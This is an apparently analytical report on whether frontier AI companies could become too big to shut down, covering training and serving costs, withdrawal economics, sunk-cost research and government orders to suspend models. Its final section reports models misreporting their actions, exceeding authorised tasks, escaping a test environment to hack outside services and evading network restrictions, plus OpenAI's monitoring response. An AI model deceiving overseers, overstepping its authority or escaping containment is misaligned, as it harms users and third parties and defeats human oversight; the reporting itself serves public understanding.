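# Can frontier AI companies become too big to shut down? Training costs, economic dependence and government leverage

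## What it means for an AI company to be too big to shut down

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic took its two newest AI models offline within hours in response to a letter from the US government. Eleven days earlier, the company had announced that it had filed draft papers to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of a small group of "frontier" companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI. As these companies have grown, so has the worry that one of them, or one of its models, could become so costly to stop that nobody would stop it, however good the reason.

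A firm or a model is too big to shut down if those with the power to stop it will not do so because stopping it would hurt them, even when it would prevent more harm to society than it caused. Whether any real company fits this definition depends a good deal on what it does and where its money goes.

### How an AI company works

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through a training run, a long computation in which specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Further training then fits the model for particular work, such as writing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds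 of millions of dollars.

The training run that produces a released model is only the last step in developing it. Companies first pay for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. They estimate shares of 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, are thin evidence, but in all three cases most of the money does not go into any single model.

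After training, the weights are a file that the company can copy, store or delete. To serve the model, the company loads that file onto chips and uses it to answer customers' requests. Every request uses chips and electricity, so the cost of serving rises with use and ends when the company stops answering. To take a model offline, the company only has to stop sending requests to it. It can bring the model back just as fast because it still has the file.

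Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, these resales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the same three companies rent computing power to Anthropic.

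Compute, meaning chips, data centres and the power to run them, is the largest expense. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute for serving users, and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, which the group could not separate. These estimates rely on press reports. Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, provided firmer figures in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion.

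Companies have to order this capacity years before they know how much of it they will sell. Tully counts seven Anthropic contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion, possibly because he includes purchases the company expects to make later. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company goes bankrupt if it plans for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and revenue grows only fivefold.

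### What can be stopped, by whom and for how long

"Shutting down AI" can refer to at least five different acts.

| What stops | What it involves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A release | The company keeps a finished model off the market | Older models, and use of the new one in-house |
| A model | The company cuts off access to one model | Its other models and the rest of the business |
| A service | The company stops answering customers' requests altogether | Research, staff and the stored weights |
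| A company | The business closes or passes to new owners | Possibly the models, if a buyer keeps serving them |
| An industry | All frontier developers stop together | Models whose weights are already public |

The June letter stopped two models. The company's other models all stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The last row of the table has a hard limit because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall these open-weight models afterwards.

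How long a shutdown lasts matters as much as what it covers. "Shutdown" is the general word for stopping a model, a service or a company. A suspension takes a model offline but allows for its return, whereas a withdrawal takes it out of use for good while the company carries on. At its second-quarter rate Anthropic takes in about $127 million a day, so a week without service would cost it a little under $900 million in sales. Closing the company for good would leave it with no revenue to pay suppliers' claims on the non-cancellable part of its contracts, about $441 billion on Tully's figures. A government that is ready to impose a week's lost sales may well be unwilling to close the company.

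Management can instruct its own staff to stop anything in the table except the industry. A government needs a law to act, and people disagree about how much authority existing law provides. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 op-ed in Common Dreams, objects that no US authority has the power to license frontier AI or halt it before it becomes too dangerous, and that the securities regulator can delay a share offering but cannot block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The June letter got around this gap by using export controls, which restrict what foreign nationals may obtain.

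Courts can order a stop or reverse one. After the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts a supplier's use in government work, a California judge ruled for the company and a judge in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case, Hindustan Times reports. Creditors act when a company fails to pay its debts, whether or not its models are dangerous. Bankruptcy does not necessarily take a model offline, since whoever buys the weights can keep offering the model to users.

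### Being stopped and being saved

The older phrase "too big to fail" describes a firm whose collapse would do so much damage that people expect the state to rescue it, as the US government rescued banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, argues that a failure of OpenAI would spread through chip orders and loans secured by chips. He still does not think the company is too big to fail, because he does not expect the government to step in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company should fail if it makes mistakes it cannot fix.

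Whether an AI company is too big to shut down depends on whether anyone will stop it, which is a separate question from whether anyone will save it. A state can rescue a company and still switch off its model. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the government should take over the companies if they fail and run them as public laboratories overseen by Congress, with no generous payout for investors. The plan would give the state control of the companies, but the state would also lose any revenue given up in a shutdown, which could make officials slower to order one.

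Conversely, a government could be willing to let a frontier AI company go bankrupt but never dare to order a popular model offline. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that nothing in the technology industry is too big to fail. He cites David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who counted at least five major US frontier companies and expected others to replace any that failed.

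Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI wants to seem too big to fail more than it wants an actual bailout, because a politician who fears a stock-market crash will hesitate to end support for the industry. Leicht is referring to permits, copyright and energy policy. The same fear could plausibly make politicians reluctant to order a model stopped, but this extends Leicht's argument and needs its own evidence.

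### A test

Three quantities help to separate a captured decision from a sensible one.

- *H* is the expected harm that stopping would avoid: the probability of the harm times its size.
- *S* is the cost of stopping to society, such as work that users can no longer do.
- *D* is the part of the cost that falls on whoever makes the decision, including the political cost.

Stopping is worthwhile if *H* exceeds *S*. The strong claim is that *D* prevents stopping even then. If *H* is below *S*, leaving the model running is a sound decision, not evidence that the industry has captured its overseers, even if the industry lobbied hard for that decision.

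An example with invented numbers shows how the strong claim could come true. Suppose that stopping a model would spare society an expected harm of 50 but cause it a harm of 20. The minister in charge would suffer political damage of 10 from falling markets and angry users, and could hope for only 5 in credit, because voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster. The minister leaves the model running, and society is worse off by 30. If stopping the model would prevent a harm of only 15, the minister would still leave it running for the same selfish reasons, but this would be the right decision because stopping it would do more harm than it prevented.

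For a company's management, *D* also includes lost revenue. If Anthropic withdrew a model and its customers moved to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose the revenue, but society would bear only the trouble of switching and any difference in quality. Stopping a model can therefore ruin a company while barely affecting everyone else. Substitutes also reduce *H*, because stopping one model avoids little harm if a rival sells another with the same dangerous ability. Schneier and Sanders describe the best models as largely interchangeable, with open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind. If they are right, stopping any single model would disrupt society less, and prevent less harm, than it appears.

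*H* is by far the hardest of the three to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams. If that number is right, *H* is enormous for the industry as a whole, but not necessarily for one model from one company. An official who hesitates to order a shutdown may simply be unsure how large *H* is.

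So a failure to stop proves little by itself, even where *H* probably exceeded *S*. The decision-maker may have lacked the legal power, misjudged the danger or expected a competitor to fill the gap. Anthropic's position illustrates the last of these. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. But on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will not slow down on its own because it regards a slowdown as useful only across the industry. That reason concerns rivals, and it would also apply to a small company with no debts. Only evidence that the decision-maker would have acted had they stood to lose less would support the claim that a company is too big to shut down.

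### The argument and the main reply to it

Laid out in steps, the case that frontier companies are becoming too big to shut down runs as follows.

1. The money invested in training makes it costly to withdraw a model.
2. Users depend on the company, so stopping it would disrupt their work.
3. Lenders, suppliers and stock markets depend on it, so stopping it would spread losses.
4. Public shareholders add to the cost, because a listing gives many more people a stake in the company's growth.
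5. These costs deter those who hold the power to stop it.

There are arguments for and against each premise. Against the first, Schneier and Sanders point out that frontier models lose their value within months, when a newer one appears, so less is lost by withdrawing an old one. In support of the second, *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. That is evidence that many large companies use Anthropic's products, but $100,000 is a small bill for a company of that size and doesn't show how much losing the product would hurt it.

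The third premise rests on a comparison with the banks of 2008, which Mint's *Is OpenAI becoming too big to fail?* describes as both too big and too interconnected to fail. In one of Anthropic's chip deals, for example, a specially created company raised $35 billion, mostly with the backing of the chipmaker Broadcom, to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying the rent, others would lose money too.

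The fourth premise became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion (Wilcox, 2026, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*). A month earlier, Common Dreams had warned that once pension and index funds held the shares, a vast number of investors would fight any proposal to slow down, and that non-cancellable contracts would discourage a pause even if the company's safety researchers recommended one. The claim about investors was a prediction, made before Anthropic had any public shareholders.

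The conclusion depends on the fifth premise, because a government might still stop the company even if the first four were true. The first four also weaken the strong claim in one respect, because real disruption to users and losses to lenders raise *S* as well as *D*. The more society depends on a company, the greater the harm has to be before stopping it is worthwhile, and the more often a refusal to stop it will be defensible.

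Those who doubt the whole argument reply that a state controls the people, buildings and contracts of a firm on its soil. Staff must obey its courts, data centres draw power from grids it regulates, and suppliers and customers under its jurisdiction must drop the firm if the law requires it. On this view, the company's size gives it lawyers and lobbyists but no way to refuse. The obvious example is the June letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, drew the lesson for investors that the government was willing to switch off a flagship product overnight.

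The reply makes a strong case that the government has the power to act, but a weaker one that it would be willing to. Fable 5 had been on the market for only days when the letter arrived, so customers had little time to build their work around it, and Anthropic had no public shareholders yet. The fifth premise would face a much harder test if the order were against a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year, from a company whose shares were held in millions of pension accounts.

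## Sunk training costs and the price of withdrawing a model

The first premise of the argument, that money invested in training makes a model costly to withdraw, is appealing. A frontier developer spends billions of dollars before a new model earns anything, and investors put up that money expecting the return that managers promised them. If the company withdraws the model soon after launch, the return never comes, and years of research and electricity have produced nothing that customers can buy. The board will therefore look hard for reasons to keep the model on sale. According to this argument, a larger training bill makes withdrawal less likely.

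Training is a sunk cost, meaning money already spent that no later decision can recover. The training bill is the same whether the board keeps the model on sale or withdraws it, so it is not a reason to keep selling the model. The board can only affect money that has yet to come in or go out.

An avoidable cost is one that ends if the activity ends, such as the electricity used to serve a model. Quasi-rent, a term the economist Alfred Marshall coined in the nineteenth century, is the revenue from an asset that is already paid for, minus avoidable cost. A model that was expensive to train but has few customers earns little quasi-rent, so its owner loses little by withdrawing it.

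### What withdrawal costs the company

A company that withdraws one model usually keeps some of the money, because some customers move to its other models. It may also owe refunds or penalties. The price of withdrawing a model is then

*L* = *n* × (*q* − *k*) + *R* + *P*

where *n* is the number of months the model would otherwise have gone on earning, *q* is its quasi-rent per month, *k* is the extra margin per month from customers who move to the company's other models, *R* is refunds and *P* is contract penalties. If the margins change from month to month, one adds up the months separately. The training cost does not appear.

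Refunds and penalties are probably small for Anthropic. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile, reports that 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from metered use and only 21% from subscriptions. Customers who pay per request have nothing to claim back when the requests stop. At the end of September, Anthropic also had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, but that figure covers all its models, and customers whose contracts let them use any Claude model might switch to another.

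Avoidable cost is harder to estimate, because serving a model mostly means occupying chips. If the company rents those chips by the month, it can return them and avoid the whole rent. If it rents them on a contract it cannot cancel, as with most of Anthropic's commitments, it still owes the rent but can use the chips for something else. Anthropic says in its S-1 that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A company in that position can use the freed chips for another model or stop renting expensive short-term capacity. Sacra reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of such capacity in the third quarter.

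This would change in a slump. Suppose a model brings in $1 billion a month and uses chips that cost $150 million a month. If the company can return or reuse the chips, withdrawing the model costs it $850 million a month. If the chips would sit idle under a fixed contract, it loses nearly the full $1 billion. So a company with spare capacity loses more by withdrawing a model than a company that is short of chips, even if their sales are identical.

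The formula covers a model that the company stops selling. Stopping its use in-house as well would cost more. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Losing the best model for that work could slow development of the next one, and that delay would not appear in sales figures. An older model could presumably do much of this work, though less well.

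### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $3 billion training a model that would earn $0.9 billion a month, after serving costs, for eight months, or $7.2 billion in total. If the company withdraws the model on launch day, it still earns a quarter of that, $1.8 billion, from customers who use an older model instead. Assuming no refunds or penalties, and ignoring discounting, withdrawal costs $5.4 billion.

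The table repeats the sum for a cheaper and a dearer training run. All the numbers are invented.

| Training cost | Profit if the model stays on sale | Profit if withdrawn at launch | Price of withdrawal | Highest chance of withdrawal at which training pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $6.2bn | $0.8bn | $5.4bn | about 81% |
| $3bn | $4.2bn | −$1.2bn | $5.4bn | about 44% |
| $5bn | $2.2bn | −$3.2bn | $5.4bn | about 7% |

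Withdrawing the model costs the same in every row, but the project's overall result depends on the training bill. With a $1 billion bill the project still ends in profit, and with a $5 billion bill it loses $3.2 billion. A board may find the second outcome much harder to accept.

The price of withdrawing a model falls the longer it has been on sale. After four months, the company has already earned half the margin, and withdrawal costs $2.7 billion. After six months, it costs $1.35 billion. A one-month suspension costs about $0.68 billion if customers come back afterwards and the same quarter of the margin moves to the older model in the meantime. If customers switch to a rival and stay there, the price is higher because the company also loses part of what it would have earned on later models.

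The last column of the table covers the company's decision, before spending anything, whether to train the new model. Without it, the company would still earn $1.8 billion from the older model, so a new model that stays on sale adds $5.4 billion. If there is a chance *w* that the company will have to withdraw the new model at launch, the expected gain before training costs is (1 − *w*) × $5.4 billion. Training is profitable on average only if that exceeds the training cost. If training costs $3 billion, *w* must be below 1 − 3/5.4, or about 44%. At $5 billion, it must be below about 7%.

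### Where training spending still counts

Training costs cannot rationally affect the decision to withdraw a finished model, but they strongly affect whether anyone trains the next one. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of withdrawal at launch from 10% to 30%, the expected profit on the $3 billion run drops from $1.86 billion to $0.78 billion, and the run still goes ahead. The $5 billion run loses money on average even at 10%. As training gets more expensive relative to what a model earns, a smaller risk of withdrawal is enough to put investors off.

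This gives a company, and perhaps a government, a forward-looking reason to hesitate, because one withdrawal may lead investors to expect more. How much that should worry a government depends on which models it stops. If it stops only models whose dangers outweigh their benefits, it discourages investment only in such models and gives developers a reason to spend more on making the next one safe. If its orders are arbitrary, or if it waits until the money is spent and then threatens an order to extract concessions (economists call this hold-up), it will discourage investment in useful models too. The effect on investment also depends on when models are withdrawn. If this typically happens halfway through a model's life, the $5 billion run is still worthwhile at a withdrawal risk of up to about 15%.

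Training spending also matters if the company borrowed to pay for it. The debt affects whether the company can survive withdrawing the model, although it does not add to the price of withdrawal, because the company owes it either way. A firm that needs a model's margin to make next month's loan payment will resist withdrawal far more than a firm with cash in the bank, even when the model earns both the same amount.

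Anthropic looks like the firm with cash in the bank. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its liquidity at the end of September at $146.6 billion, including an unused credit line. The $5.4 billion loss in the example would be under 4% of that, but it would equal most of the $6.6 billion in cash that Sacra reports Anthropic's operations brought in over the first nine months of 2026. The company also has to pay its compute bills from the same cash.

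Anthropic's reported losses are a misleading guide to what it has to repay. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this came from a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. Hindustan Times explains that the charge grew because the company had become more valuable. Mowshowitz considers the notes to be effectively shares already, and shareholders who lose money on a withdrawn model cannot demand repayment.

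OpenAI had less financial room to withdraw a model in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reproduces figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. A company losing $20.9 billion a year from operations has to keep raising money, and withdrawing its main model would make that harder. This pressure comes from what the company still has to pay rather than from what it has already spent on training, so it would be just as strong if training had been cheap and staff expensive.

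### Experiments on the sunk-cost fallacy

Managers may also let money already spent sway them when it shouldn't. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, ran the best-known experiments on this. In one, participants imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that did the same thing and was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 participants, 41 (85%) said the company should spend the last 10% of the money to finish its own plane. A second group was told about the same rival, but their company had not started a project, and an employee was suggesting that it spend its last $1 million of research funds on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed. Both groups were deciding whether to spend the same amount on a plane with the same poor prospects, so the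 difference came from the earlier spending.

Arkes and Blumer also tested people who had spent their own money. They randomly charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets at a university theatre the full price of $15, or $13, or $8 for the same ticket. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, while each discount group averaged about 3.3. The difference faded in the second half. They also found that students who had taken economics courses were no less prone to the sunk-cost effect.

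People seem to put more money into a failing investment when they made the original decision themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw asked business students to divide research money between the divisions of an imaginary company. When a division did badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9 million from students who were told somebody else had chosen it. This is worrying for AI companies because the people who would decide whether to withdraw a model are often the people who decided to train it.

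Later studies support a smaller and less regular effect. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket, and if they had got it free. People were keener to go when they had paid, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, usually counted as a small effect. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Friedman and colleagues (2007) had participants play a computer game for real money, digging for treasure on islands that had cost more or less to reach. Sunk costs had a surprisingly small and inconsistent effect on how long they stayed. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2021), Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell let participants earn a lottery ticket by working, then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. About 23% kept the worse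 ticket. Some of them were probably just attached to something they already owned, and the economists estimated that this attachment explained about a third of the effect.

The bias is real but far from universal, and its size depends heavily on the setting. None of these experiments involved a board, a profitable product or a danger to other people. The airline question is about spending more on a failure, whereas a board deciding whether to withdraw a popular but risky model has a selfish reason to keep it even without the fallacy, because the model makes money. The bias would matter mainly in close cases, such as a model that was expensive to train but is selling poorly.

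The sunk-cost effect would also apply more to the company than to the state, because officials who did not approve the training budget have no past decision of their own to justify. The company might still tell them that an order to withdraw the model would "waste" billions, and the experiments suggest that this could persuade some of them.

Some behaviour that looks like the sunk cost fallacy is reasonable. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that people can sensibly consider past spending when it carries information, affects their reputation or has left them short of money. A chief executive who drops a $5 billion project, for example, may find it harder to raise money for the next one, and the decision should take that future cost into account.

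Most of the apparent link between training costs and staying on sale probably exists because training costs reflect expected revenue. Companies rarely spend $5 billion on a model unless they expect it to earn more than that. Expensive models therefore usually have the most revenue to lose, so training cost alone predicts which models stay on sale. But if a model cost $5 billion to train and earned just $50 million a month, withdrawing it at launch would cost only $0.3 billion under the example's other assumptions.

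### Training and serving costs in the accounts

Anthropic's accounts show how much training costs and the price of withdrawing a model can differ. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives accounts up to June 2026, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. Tom's Hardware used the original filing to work out how much of the compute bill went on serving customers. The table compares those results with the earlier estimate for 2025 and the reported OpenAI accounts.

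| Company and period | Training, research and internal use | Serving paying customers | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20bn | $1.02bn | $1.16bn | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | $4.5bn | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93bn | $2.38bn | $16.29bn | Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | no split | no split | $13.07bn | Cape Fear Advisors |

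The rows are not perfectly comparable. Epoch AI derived its serving cost from a reported gross margin of 40%. Its revenue figure was close to the $4.585 billion that Sacra gives from the filing. Tom's Hardware estimated the training and research figures by subtracting from the total what Anthropic spent on paying customers and the most it might have spent on free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware puts at $640 million for the first half of 2026. According to the published figures for OpenAI, close to half of all its costs went to Microsoft, its main compute supplier, but the share of that spent on training is not given.

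Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Its revenue minus the cost of serving customers rose roughly a hundredfold, from about $0.14 billion to $13.9 billion. In early 2025 the company kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and it could have stopped selling its models with almost no loss of margin. A year later it kept 85 cents. The growth in its training budget therefore greatly understates the growth in what it would lose by withdrawing its models.

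The 85 cents overstates the quasi-rent, because other costs also end when sales end. Anthropic kept 66 cents after cloud resellers' fees and marketing. Some marketing spending would continue, since a company that loses one model still has others to advertise, so the true figure is probably between the two.

In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, more than in the whole first half, according to Sacra, and the ratio of revenue to that spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72. Neither ratio measures the margin on serving customers, because the compute figure includes research. The accounts don't show whether the expensive short-term capacity was used for serving or research. If it was used for serving, each dollar of sales brought in less margin than in the first half, and withdrawing a model would have cost less per dollar of sales. If it was used for research, the margin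 on sales hardly changed.

So much research compute goes on experiments and unreleased models that the $5.93 billion is also not the cost of the models Anthropic was selling at the time. If the company withdraws a model, it can no longer use the weights in its products, but it keeps much of what it learned from that research, along with the methods, the data and the researchers who know what went wrong.

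### How long a model stays valuable

The number of months left, *n*, matters as much as the monthly margin. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, says a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, has a half-life of six to 12 months. If a model's margin faded at the same rate, starting from the example's $0.9 billion a month, withdrawal at launch would cost about $5.8 billion with a six-month half-life and $11.7 billion with a 12-month one. After a year on sale, withdrawal would cost about $1.5 billion or $5.8 billion, respectively. But test scores are an imperfect guide to sales. PitchBook says the cost of switching supplier does not fade the way a benchmark lead does, which would keep some customers paying for longer.

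Anthropic's release schedule suggests that models have shorter commercial lives. It released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.1 by September. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% and that Opus 5.5, in another line of Claude models, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. After such a release, few customers have much reason to stay with the older version, except those who have tested their software on it and don't want to repeat the work. If the model in the example had only three months to earn money, withdrawing it at launch would cost $2.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

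Replacement also lowers prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is small compared with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, and growing use more than made up for it, but the margin in the formula therefore tends to shrink over a model's life. A model earns most of its money early, so withdrawing it at launch costs much more than withdrawing it a few months later.

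Rivals can also shorten a model's life. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports a calculation by the analyst Henry Blodget that Anthropic's revenue grew by 88% in February 2026 but by only 4% in September. Anthropic's filing mentions seasonal effects. Mowshowitz attributes the weak quarter partly to the models, since users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's competing Astra was impressive. If he is right, a model's remaining value can drop within weeks for reasons its owner does not control, and a forecast made at launch is a poor guide to what a later withdrawal will cost.

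A model's short useful life makes withdrawal cheaper but suspension relatively more costly. An oil company that stops pumping for a month still has the oil, but a model with a useful life of eight months loses an eighth of it by going offline for a month, because its successor and rivals will still arrive on schedule. A suspension of a few months can therefore cost the company nearly as much as a permanent withdrawal.

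A more serious weakness of the short-life argument is that it assumes the company can sell the successor. If a company withdraws a model because of a dangerous ability, the next model will probably have more of that ability. The company then loses the margin on every new model until it finds a fix or persuades the authorities that the danger is tolerable. In the example, a ban that also covered the next two models, each with the same eight months of sales, would cost $16.2 billion. The quarter of the margin that the company keeps on its old model would also shrink as that model fell further behind. Withdrawal therefore costs little when the fault is specific to one model, such as a botched update, and far more when the fault comes with the capability that customers are paying for.

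A fix does not always require new training. According to Sacra, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, sold with different safeguards to different customers. Their developer could withdraw one product and keep selling the other, or reissue the withdrawn one with tighter limits. It would then lose only the customers who wanted what the limits block.

### What the accounts leave out

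None of these published accounts covers a single model. Anthropic reports revenue, serving costs and research spending for the whole company, and its filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The company does not disclose how it divides that compute between training, research and serving, so even the company-wide margin depends on an accounting choice that outsiders cannot check. MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI took their research spending directly from those accounts but still had to estimate the cost of their final training runs.

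Outsiders can estimate an upper limit on the cost of a suspension. Anthropic took in about $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter. If it kept between 66 and 85 cents of each dollar, as in the first half, all its models combined earned between $3.7 billion and $4.8 billion a month, and suspending any one would cost less than that in immediate margin. The $0.9 billion in the worked example would be about a fifth to a quarter of the total, which is plausible for a leading model, though Anthropic has published nothing to confirm it.

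The hardest number to estimate is *k*, the share of the model's margin that the company keeps when customers move to its other models. In the example, raising *k* from a quarter to three quarters cuts the price of withdrawal at launch from $5.4 billion to $1.8 billion. Anthropic could measure that share from its sales records after a suspension. Investors see only quarterly totals, which combine the effect of a few weeks without one model with the effects of price cuts, new releases and the summer holidays.

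## When companies hold back or withdraw models themselves

A company can shelve a finished model despite the money spent on training it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, after internal safety tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user.

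### Shelving a finished model

OpenAI kept the base model, the product of the first stage of training, to train it further. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update than they would have with an October launch, and they could still use the original GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

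OpenAI has not said what the delay cost. In the previous section's example, a new model earns $0.9 billion a month after serving costs. If enough customers stay with the current version for the company to keep three quarters of that margin, a delay of this length would cost roughly $0.1 billion to $0.4 billion. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why shelving an update is much easier than withdrawing a model that has no close substitute.

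OpenAI held the model back partly because of its quality as a product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task got hard, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and ensuring it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised. A business that hands its accounts to an AI model doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI might have shelved this model for commercial reasons alone. The decision is good evidence that a company can write off a finished product, but weaker evidence that it would give up revenue to protect other people.

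Google's reasons for holding back Gemini 3.5 Pro, its flagship, seem to have been entirely commercial. In May 2026 Google said it expected to release the model the following month. It missed that date partly because the model was weak at writing software, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* adds that current and former employees blamed Google's complex organisation, and that many staff feared the company was losing its competitive edge. Google kept selling smaller models in the meantime. By early September it had released four Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Google eventually shelved 3.5 Pro.

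Google has not published how much it spent training 3.5 Pro, but a flagship model is unlikely to have been cheap to train. Dropping it still made sense if it would have earned little more than it cost to run. That is likely, because it trailed its rivals at programming, one of the main things customers pay for.

### Pausing training

OpenAI also stopped training twice in 2026. In July, its models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI model host Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Early evidence then suggested that Astra, still in development, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. OpenAI slowed Astra's release, possibly the first time a frontier company had delayed one of its own models over hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release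 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the tighter security but gives no sum. OpenAI now monitors far more of its models' activity during training and testing, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. This monitoring will continue, so the lasting safeguards could easily cost more than the pause.

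The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training that was supposed to be offline got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models.

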